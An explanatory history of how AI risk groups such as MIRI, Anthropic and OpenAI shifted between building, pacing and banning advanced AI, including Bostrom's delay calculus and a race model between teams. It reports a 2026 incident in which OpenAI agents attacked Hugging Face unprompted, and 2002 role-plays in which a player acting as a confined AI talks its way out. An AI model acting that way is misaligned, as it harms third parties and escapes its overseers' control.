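# How and Why AI Risk Communities Changed Their Stance on Accelerating AI Capabilities

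## What accelerating AI means, and who the AI risk communities are

The AI risk communities are overlapping groups of people who believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and who act on that belief. They have never agreed for long on how fast AI should be developed. Since 2000, some have tried to build smarter-than-human AI themselves, some have founded or joined the companies that now lead the field, some have refused to do work that might help those companies, and some have campaigned for a pause or a ban. A fair number have done more than one of these. The clearest example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI writes on its history page that its founders started it in 2000 "with the goal of accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". It now holds that "the only reasonable response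 is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody works out how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

Acceleration means any act that brings more capable AI sooner than it would otherwise have come, whether or not that was the purpose. People trying to make AI safe can therefore accelerate it too. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work could emerge and threaten humanity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who endorsed *Superintelligence*. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, but they might have done so without the book. Many arguments over who accelerated what stall on this kind of question, because they compare what happened with an alternative that nobody can observe.

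### Capabilities, alignment and the frontier

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and alignment is the work of making it pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the incident to distinguish the two concepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The attack did minimal economic damage, but he wrote that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*" could have caused a catastrophe.

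The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, together with the work of surpassing them. That work increasingly involves AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei thinks this has driven much of the speed-up since mid-2026.

Working on alignment without also advancing capabilities is possible in principle but hard in practice. The standard example is the method that taught chatbots to follow instructions. After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. Asked to explain photosynthesis to a child, it may produce four more requests of the same kind, because worksheets often list such requests together. The user doesn't get a good answer, even though the model contains the information for one. In early 2022 OpenAI researchers published a remedy, which they presented as alignment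 research. They first trained a model to imitate good answers written by people. People then ranked several of its outputs, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the first model further to produce outputs that the second would score highly. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

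This counted as alignment under the definitions above, because the model now did more of what its users intended. It also did much to turn a research system into a product ordinary people would pay for. OpenAI used a close relative of the method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Money and competitors followed, and so did public alarm. MIRI credits ChatGPT's success with a far wider discussion of extinction risk than before.

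Amodei argues that alignment research also depends on capability progress, because researchers need capable models to study. He says that slowing down in 2023 to work on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and he calls current models a "gold mine". People who accept this argument have a reason to want some capability progress before slowing down, unless they expect dangerous models to arrive before the useful lessons do. MIRI's researchers worked on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and by 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic that their research, or the field's, would produce useful results in time. This experience doesn't settle whether alignment research needs more capable models.

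### The groups

The oldest strand of the AI risk communities goes back to the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, where people who wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits discussed, among other things, machines smarter than themselves. Much of the argument came from the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. According to Fisher and Severini's summary of his 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge expected humanity to move past its present form because technology would keep accelerating, intelligent machines would set off an explosion of intelligence, and people would want an advantage over their competitors too badly to hold back.

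Eliezer Yudkowsky had been involved with one such group, the Extropians, according to the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it took the name MIRI in 2013. The forum LessWrong grew out of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI that Yudkowsky began writing in 2006, and much of the later argument took place there.

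Money also came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them put preventing human extinction near the top. Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, had granted MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the movement's own forum. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says the movement has heavily influenced the whole field's direction.

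Safety staff at the companies study, test and restrain the models that their colleagues are making more capable. Several senior safety staff from Anthropic, Google and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies. People who direct capabilities work also signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Senior academics mostly joined late. According to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published a widely read warning in April 2014 with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in May 2023 over fears about where AI was heading. That month he also signed a statement on extinction risk published by the nonprofit Center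 for AI Safety.

Campaigners for a pause are the newest group, though some of them were already involved in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others set up in 2014, first used a $10 million gift from Musk to pay for research on keeping AI beneficial. In March 2023 it published an open letter whose signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

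Many critics of AI do not belong to the AI risk communities. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that AI already causes, while safety researchers try to anticipate harms from capabilities AI may develop. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model score how far each one dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. People who oppose data centres in their towns, or who doubt that AI will amount to much, are also not part of the risk communities, even when they want the same slowdown.

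Some of those critics group together what members consider several separate movements. *Whose Safety?* (2026) treats AI safety as a single insular community with shared methods and overlapping funders and, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, traces its intellectual roots to eugenics. The groups do share some funders and vocabulary. But a shared ideology predicts very little about how fast someone thinks AI should advance, and people who have the same funders and have read the same works have taken opposite positions on it.

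### Four stances

These people do share a conviction that continued AI development will change society profoundly. Fisher and Severini call anyone who holds it a transformationalist, and they argue that it creates pressure to develop transformative AI before anybody else does. It is also the only reason to want a ban. Four stances recur among people who hold this conviction.

1. Build it first. If superintelligence is coming anyway, the outcome depends on who makes it, so careful people should get there before careless ones. This was the Singularity Institute's early plan. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The plan works only if the careful group can win, and knows how to align what it builds.
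2. Build it carefully at the frontier. Here nobody has to win outright. A careful company stays close enough to the lead to study the best models and to pull its rivals towards better habits, which Amodei calls a race to the top.
3. Avoid adding to progress. A person or institute declines capabilities jobs and keeps back results that could help the labs, without demanding anything of others. MIRI took this line in 2018, when it began to keep most new research private by default. The cost is influence, and the benefit depends on whether someone else would soon have found the same thing.
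4. Slow or stop everyone. Restraint by one party achieves little if its rivals carry on, so the rule has to bind them all. This needs governments, and probably some way for rival countries to check on each other.

Amodei gives his longest defense of building at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies that lost out, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes the main objection, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His defense depends on whether the influence on rivals outweighs this acceleration, and his evidence for the influence is largely his own account of Anthropic's hiring.

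The stance of slowing or stopping everyone includes both pausing and pacing. A pause is a halt to training more capable models, for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Pacing, the word the labs adopted in 2026, means slowing capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei and MIRI both want a slowdown, but Amodei wants pacing and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", while MIRI wants a halt.

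Some people also combine stances. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories explain that one person can hold both views because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A record of someone's stance should therefore list what they do under the present rules separately from the rules they would like.

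### How a community's stance can change

A community's stance can change in three ways that look alike from outside: its members change their minds, new members replace or outnumber the old ones, or the community splits.

In January 2026, Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He attributes this shift to changes in AI rather than a change of mind, saying that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then".

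Statements from the time are more reliable than later recollections, which tend to simplify what happened. MIRI now dates its turn to alignment to between 2000 and 2003, while Wikipedia dates it to 2005. Until 2006, the institute's tax forms listed its purpose as building a self-improving AI. All three can be right, since a person can discover the alignment problem and still intend to build the AI, but a historian who had only one of these sources would misunderstand what happened.

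Replacement can change a community's average opinion without anyone changing their mind, as when worried newcomers fill a forum of early enthusiasts. Lists of members or signatories, with the dates people joined, can provide evidence of replacement, but they can also mislead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a campaign that sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres once led, and that company co-founders and chief scientists now champion. The campaign gained new members, but some of them may have changed their minds in order to join, and only their earlier statements can show whether they did.

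In a split, people who disagree stop sharing an organisation. According to The Irish Times (2026), Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 to co-found Anthropic after clashing with Altman over OpenAI's direction and over guardrails on AI. After such a departure, the remaining organisation can appear to have changed its stance when it has only lost its dissenters. Splits can be traced through resignations and the founding documents of any organisation the leavers set up.

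Evidence of someone's stance deserves more weight, roughly, the more that person gives up by acting on it. Public statements usually require little sacrifice. *Pacing the Frontier* did not oblige its signatories to stop working, and it asked for government help in developing the tools to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Financial commitments are stronger evidence, though they also give people a stake in the outcome. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Musk, who endorsed Amodei's September call within hours, sells Anthropic a great deal of data centre capacity. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

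Job changes are more telling, since people give up salary and standing when they leave. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, then quit the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, 2026).

Training runs are probably the best evidence, because a company that delays one gives its competitors more time. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Outsiders must still take the company's word for why it delayed, which is part of the case for Amodei's proposal that independent evaluators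 work inside each lab with access like an employee's.

### The shifts in order

The June 2026 entry rests on Quartz (2026), which reported a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro.

| Date | Who | What changed | Stance on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found it to hasten smarter-than-human AI | Build it first |
| 2000–2003 | Singularity Institute | Yudkowsky recognises the alignment problem and research turns to it | Build it first, once safe |
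| 2010 | DeepMind | Founders who take the risk seriously start a company to build general AI | Build it carefully at the frontier |
| 2014–2015 | Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and others | Prominent scientists warn of the danger and back safety research | None yet |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Altman, Musk and others found a rival lab with a safety mission | Build it carefully at the frontier |
| 2018 | MIRI | Keeps most new research private by default | Avoid adding to progress |
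| 2020–2021 | Anthropic | Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI and start a competitor | Build it carefully at the frontier |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Open letter for a pause of at least six months | Slow or stop everyone |
| May 2023 | Hinton and other academics | Hinton leaves Google; many sign the extinction statement | Warning, without a shared demand |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes a policy tying further training to safeguards | Build carefully, stop under set conditions |
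| 2023–2025 | MIRI | Moves from research to public campaigning and drafts an international agreement | Slow or stop everyone |
| October 2025 | Experts and public figures | Sign a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Slow or stop everyone |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Says the world should have the option to slow or pause | Build carefully, prepare to slow everyone |
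| July 2026 | Employees of frontier companies | Ask the US government to support tools for pacing | Build carefully, prepare to slow everyone |
| September 2026 | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Endorse slowing capability gains | Build carefully, slow everyone |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic delays a training run; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Build carefully, slow everyone |

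## 2000 to 2007: The Singularity Institute sets out to hasten superintelligence, then changes its aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky began campaigning for superintelligence at 17. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list post from November, he announced an essay called *Staring Into The Singularity* and offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The Singularity meant the creation of minds smarter than human ones. Vinge had argued that nobody could predict what would happen after that. Yudkowsky had found the idea in a library copy of one of Vinge's books. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalls thinking at once, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life".

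### Why he wanted to hurry

Part of the reason was that people were dying. Versions of *Staring Into The Singularity* put the toll at 150,000 deaths a day worldwide, and Yudkowsky thought that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of them. If so, finishing a year early would save about 55 million people. This reasoning holds only if the superintelligence is good for people, and he had a separate argument for expecting that.

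The fullest version of that argument comes from autobiographical posts Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), reconstructs his reasoning in 1997. He argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so people can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, something really is worth doing, but humans have argued for millennia about what it is. He concluded that the question was probably too hard for humans and that they should build a mind that could answer it. To anyone who objected that such a mind might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right and so building it wouldn't be wrong.

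The argument depends on an assumption that Yudkowsky never stated, that a mind that works out what is right will then do it. But a superintelligence could fully understand what people mean by "right" and have no motive to act on it. In 2008 he wrote that he had thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that grasped it, and had taken this force to be what people mean by morality.

He also warned that he didn't trust his memory of this and found his old writing too painful to reread, but the older texts support his main point. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors", and that his readers might live to see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever those were. The word "interim" in the 1996 post also fits, since hurrying was what people were to do until something smarter found the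 real answer.

His evidence that this could happen soon was mostly about hardware. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, a hundred million times the power of a home computer, and noted that computing power had doubled every two years for 55 years. IBM was planning a machine for 2005 that would have at least a hundredth of the brain's estimated power.

### The plan, and an institute to carry it out

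Yudkowsky (2000) published *The Plan to Singularity* on January 1, 2000. It proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and keeps redesigning itself until it surpasses human ability. He wanted the seed AI finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

By then he also believed that superintelligence had to come before molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He expected nanotechnology to make possible a war that could destroy all life on Earth, and he thought superintelligence could prevent it. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He defined failure as any event that sterilised the planet and so prevented the Singularity for good, and he named nanotechnology as the most likely cause.

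The plan also aimed to speed up other people's work on AI. Yudkowsky thought a private team would be too slow, so he wanted to release the core of an AI design as open-source software, which anybody may use and improve, and let an industry grow around it. The first products would be modest tools for finding bugs in programs. Companies would pay for them because software was expensive to write, and their money and computers would then help improve the AI. A nonprofit would pay for the prototype and later for the seed AI.

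Yudkowsky and the Atkinses set up the nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, on July 27, 2000, when Yudkowsky was 20. Within weeks he declared much of the plan obsolete. The institute would use a private research team and might not need an industry at all. The reason he gave at the time was that a better understanding of seed AI might let a small team do the work with fewer resources, rather than caution about spreading dangerous methods.

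### Doubts that left the plan standing

The first doubt came the same year, over a fairly small point. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, describes realising that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life has no meaning. He could dismiss this on his own premises, since respecting their wishes would be neither right nor wrong in a meaningless universe. But those people would then have a reason to back a rival project that respected their wishes. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to fund something he would object to if he understood it.

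So he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case it didn't discover one for itself. He thought of this as patching a small hole. It was also his first attempt to specify an AI's goals in technical detail, and in his 2008 account he attributes everything that followed more to this work than to his reasons for starting it.

The main document from this stage, the near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, June 2001), defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Yudkowsky expected such systems to improve far beyond the human level, perhaps very quickly, so he argued that a design must not depend on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false, because that would stop working as the AI improved. Designers should also assume that they can't control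 it by force. He considers a hypothetical AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone.

Later alignment researchers had much the same worries, but he was still hopeful. He reasoned that everybody who hears the Riemann story knows the AI has behaved badly, so an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might need no compromises in its design. He no longer assumed that any superintelligence would be good, but he thought that a well-designed Friendly AI would, at its best, do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was.

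Meanwhile, the institute carried on as before. Around April 2001, it reported in a Foresight Institute notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that it was analysing self-improving AI and starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects. That July it launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky later said he had still intended to start coding as soon as there was enough money, and had seen Friendliness as insurance in the unlikely case that his first argument was wrong.

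He had done much the same thing once before. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky 2008) traces his fear of nanotechnology to a debate in 1997 or 1998, in which other enthusiasts insisted that defending against it would be easy. He concluded that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and that he must therefore build AI at full speed. He had been planning to do that anyway, "but now, with a different reason". The plan of January 2000 confirms that he held this second reason at the time. His case is worth remembering when a group changes its stated reasons but not its course, though a later reason can still be a good one.

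### The break in 2002

In a June 2002 email about his design, *Re: QUES: CFAI*, Yudkowsky still allowed that an objective morality might exist, and added that Friendliness could handle that case too. The change he regards as decisive came later that year, from his attempt to write a science fiction story.

The plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, along with whatever earlier events that outcome required. The effect had no mind and hadn't evolved. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that he could now compare it with human intelligence and natural selection and ask what all three had in common. His answer was that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

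On this view, intelligence steers events towards a target, and the target is a separate part of the machine. A designer could choose any target, and a more intelligent system would only be better at reaching it. Nothing would make the system evaluate whether the target was worth having. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Presumably a system still looking for its purpose would keep collecting the means to pursue one.

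In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) says he then decided to stop and admit that he wasn't ready to write code. He also gave up his earlier argument that a project which delays to be safe will lose to others that don't care about safety. He now thought that being the most careful project was no protection if even that project didn't know how to build AI safely.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that someone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group would arrive second and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that solving Friendliness couldn't be separated from building the AI, because doing the right thing "is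 not a module, it is the AI".

### What changed his mind

Argument drove nearly all of this change. The closest thing to an experiment was a pair of role-plays in 2002, listed in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In both, Yudkowsky played an AI in a sealed computer and persuaded the other player to release it. These role-plays tested whether people could keep an AI confined, and Yudkowsky had already told designers in 2001 not to rely on confinement. The games couldn't show whether a superintelligence would be good.

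Money explains very little here. The institute had no product, and it couldn't take tax-deductible donations until April 2001. As late as the winter of 2005 to 2006, its notable fundraiser was a campaign in which the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000. The only clear effect a donor had was that Yudkowsky wanted to be honest with Atkins, which pushed him towards safety. Status pushed the other way, because people who wanted to build general AI respected those who had code, or at least a start-up that would write some. Yudkowsky recalls that he lost a great deal of standing by admitting he wasn't ready to begin.

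Yudkowsky's account needs some caution because he admits in it that others had already corrected his memory once, and that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the years. He also wrote it to teach readers how to reason, which gave him a reason to present the change as one clear moment of insight. Texts from the time support the general course of the change, but they can't confirm that a short story caused it.

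Awkwardly, the same method, one person thinking hard without experiments, produced both the confidence of 1997 and the alarm of 2002. The later argument is still better. It refutes the claim that every superintelligence must be good by describing one that wouldn't be, an optimization process with an arbitrary target. The argument alone doesn't establish how likely a real project is to build such a system.

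### Still meaning to build it

After 2002 the institute still intended to build superintelligence, but it changed its view of what it had to know first. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he was looking for "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The institute cancelled Flare that year. In a paper on what a Friendly AI should aim for, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that a designer's good intentions would make no difference without a solution to the technical problem, and that growing computing power was making disaster easier to cause.

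The tax forms similarly show that in 2007 the institute changed its stated purpose to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and fostering a research community around it. The same year it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant that helped to start OpenCog, an open-source project led by Goertzel to build general AI. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the founder's conclusion that nobody was ready to write the code, and they suggest that the institute hadn't fully adopted his new view.

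Some time after LessWrong opened in February 2009, a reader noticed that a page on the institute's website still described the institute's mission as accelerating the Singularity to hasten its benefits for humanity. The reader wrote to ask about it, and the institute replied that the sentence was out of date. Yudkowsky himself had abandoned the idea more than six years earlier.

The institute also kept its view of bans. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons need. He proposed relinquishment: giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds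 of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to renounce biological weapons on its own, before the treaty against them. He wanted inspections, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. He admitted that verification would be difficult, but thought it possible.

Yudkowsky had already rejected this. In the January plan he told supporters to be ready to fight any regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed, and he raised the possibility of moving the project to Australia or even China. The table of contents of his *Creating Friendly AI* has a minus sign beside regulation and relinquishment, and a plus sign beside selective support. A later institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to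 enforce and that promoting Friendly AI is the better course.

Joy's own precedent partly supports this objection, since the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. A ban on AI also looked harder to enforce in 2000 than it does now, because Yudkowsky expected a small team with rented computers to be enough to build it, and inspectors could not watch every small team. If nanotechnology was coming anyway, banning only AI would have removed what he saw as the best defence against it. MIRI now campaigns for the kind of international ban it once thought unworkable.

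### Bostrom's sum

Even someone who accepted that AI was dangerous might still think that the 150,000 deaths a day justified taking some risk to get it sooner. Bostrom addressed this argument in a short 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". The paper came too late to explain Yudkowsky's change of mind, but it gave others a reason to reach a similar conclusion.

The paper opens with an apparent case for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live at a time. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing and counts possible future people equally, seems bound to conclude that technology should advance as fast as it can.

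Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because delay takes a small slice off a very long future, while extinction takes all of it. Suppose that the settled future would last *T* years, each as valuable as the next, and that humanity has a probability *p* of reaching it. Its expected value is then proportional to *pT*. A delay of *d* years that raises the probability by *r* changes this to (*p* + *r*)(*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

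*d* = *rT* / (*p* + *r*).

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, for example, raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent justifies a delay of up to ten million years. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent justifies a delay of nearly twenty million. He concluded that total utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed.

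For a total utilitarian, this calculation rules out valuing speed for its own sake, but it doesn't show that going slowly is safer. If waiting ten years for AI meant ten years of exposure to nanotechnological war, the delay could raise the total risk, and Yudkowsky's case for winning that race would still hold.

The result also depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considered a view on which extinction is bad only for the people it kills, not because it prevents future lives. If none of them could live to enjoy the settled future, extinction would mean that around six billion people each lost perhaps forty years of life. That loss would be terrible but comparable to those from poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would no longer override everything else. If some of them might live long enough, for instance because superintelligence cured ageing, they would have a strong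 interest in both safety and speed, since anyone who died waiting would miss that future entirely.

About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2003, and about 55 million died that year. Counting only people alive at the time, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 63 million expected deaths. If superintelligence were otherwise almost certain to arrive safely and end death, a delay that removed that one point of risk would break even after about fourteen months, compared with ten million years on the total view. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by that much about how long to wait, a problem Bostrom returned to in 2026.

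## 2008 to 2014: The speed of AI becomes a strategic question, and DeepMind is founded

Bostrom's 2003 calculation shows how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, but not whether going slower improves safety. Over the next decade, people in the risk communities worked on the second question by asking which technologies should come first and what happens when several teams race to build AI. Most of their answers favoured taking more time. During the same period, people who shared their fears founded DeepMind to build general AI, partly with money from the Singularity Institute's donors.

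### The order of inventions

Before his calculation, Bostrom had already proposed the main idea, which he called differential technological development. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argued that nobody can reliably ban a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or big factories. A few violations of a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer may do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could kill everyone. Bostrom therefore wanted to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. In biotechnology, for instance, this would mean promoting vaccines and delaying work on biological weapons.

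Speeding up all technologies doesn't achieve this. If a weapon and the vaccine against it both arrive ten years sooner, people are defenceless for just as long in between.

In 2002 Bostrom thought the idea was a reason to develop superintelligence early. He accepted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them eventually. He argued that a superintelligence built before nanotechnology could advise on policy and help build defences quickly, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument of January 2000 that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology.

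In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom kept the principle but largely reversed the advice. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a 2015 LessWrong reading guide, summarises his views on computer hardware. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which he thought was probably bad. It also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building, and it improves the chances of small projects winning, which he expected to care less about safety.

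Whether it is better to wait or hurry depends on two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in some condition, such as lacking good defences against engineered plagues. A step risk comes from a transition, and waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare. If some other catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and one more year of safety research lowers the risk of the transition to superintelligence by half a percentage point, waiting is worthwhile. If the two numbers are swapped, it is better to hurry. By 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks to be low compared with the step risk.

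The reading guide includes an objection to that judgement, based on astronomy. People can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some stage between a bare planet and a spreading civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that stage is still ahead of humanity, the obstacle is probably something other than a hostile superintelligence, which could kill its makers and then spread visibly itself. The obstacle would perhaps stop civilisations before they build AI, and waiting would be more dangerous than Bostrom thought. But the hard stage may well be in the past, for example at the origin of life, in which case the objection fails.

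Bostrom's book also contains an argument for starting AI research early, which the teaching handout *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* sets out step by step. The argument is that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that an effort that starts early will take longer to succeed because it has less technology to build on, which gives society more time to prepare. This reasoning would suit anyone about to found an AI company, but it could easily fail. An early effort may attract money and imitators that shorten the time available, and the extra years help only if somebody uses them to work on safety.

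### A race between teams

No single decision-maker chooses the order of inventions. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were already warning of an arms race that might go to whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model, which they published through Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It has four main quantities:

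- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Safety can lower a team's score by at most one point, so when µ is large, skill usually decides the race and teams gain little by being reckless.

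Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Both choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time. Now one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which equals *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. The cost comes from the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, where a disaster is now more likely by ε. That costs ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

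*s* = µ / (2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

With full enmity and µ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's chance of winning safely is 25 percent, when it would have been 50 percent if both had been careful. With µ = 2, neither team gains by cutting safety, and the risk is zero. For *n* teams, the formula becomes *s* = µ/(*en*). Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

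The risks teams take depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If two teams are fully hostile, for example, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. With full hostility, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because if it were more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

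The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer, and the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they have that information. The other patterns have exceptions. More information can sometimes lower the risk. At µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability run a 56 percent risk, which falls to 42 percent if they also know each other's. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.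 At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent.

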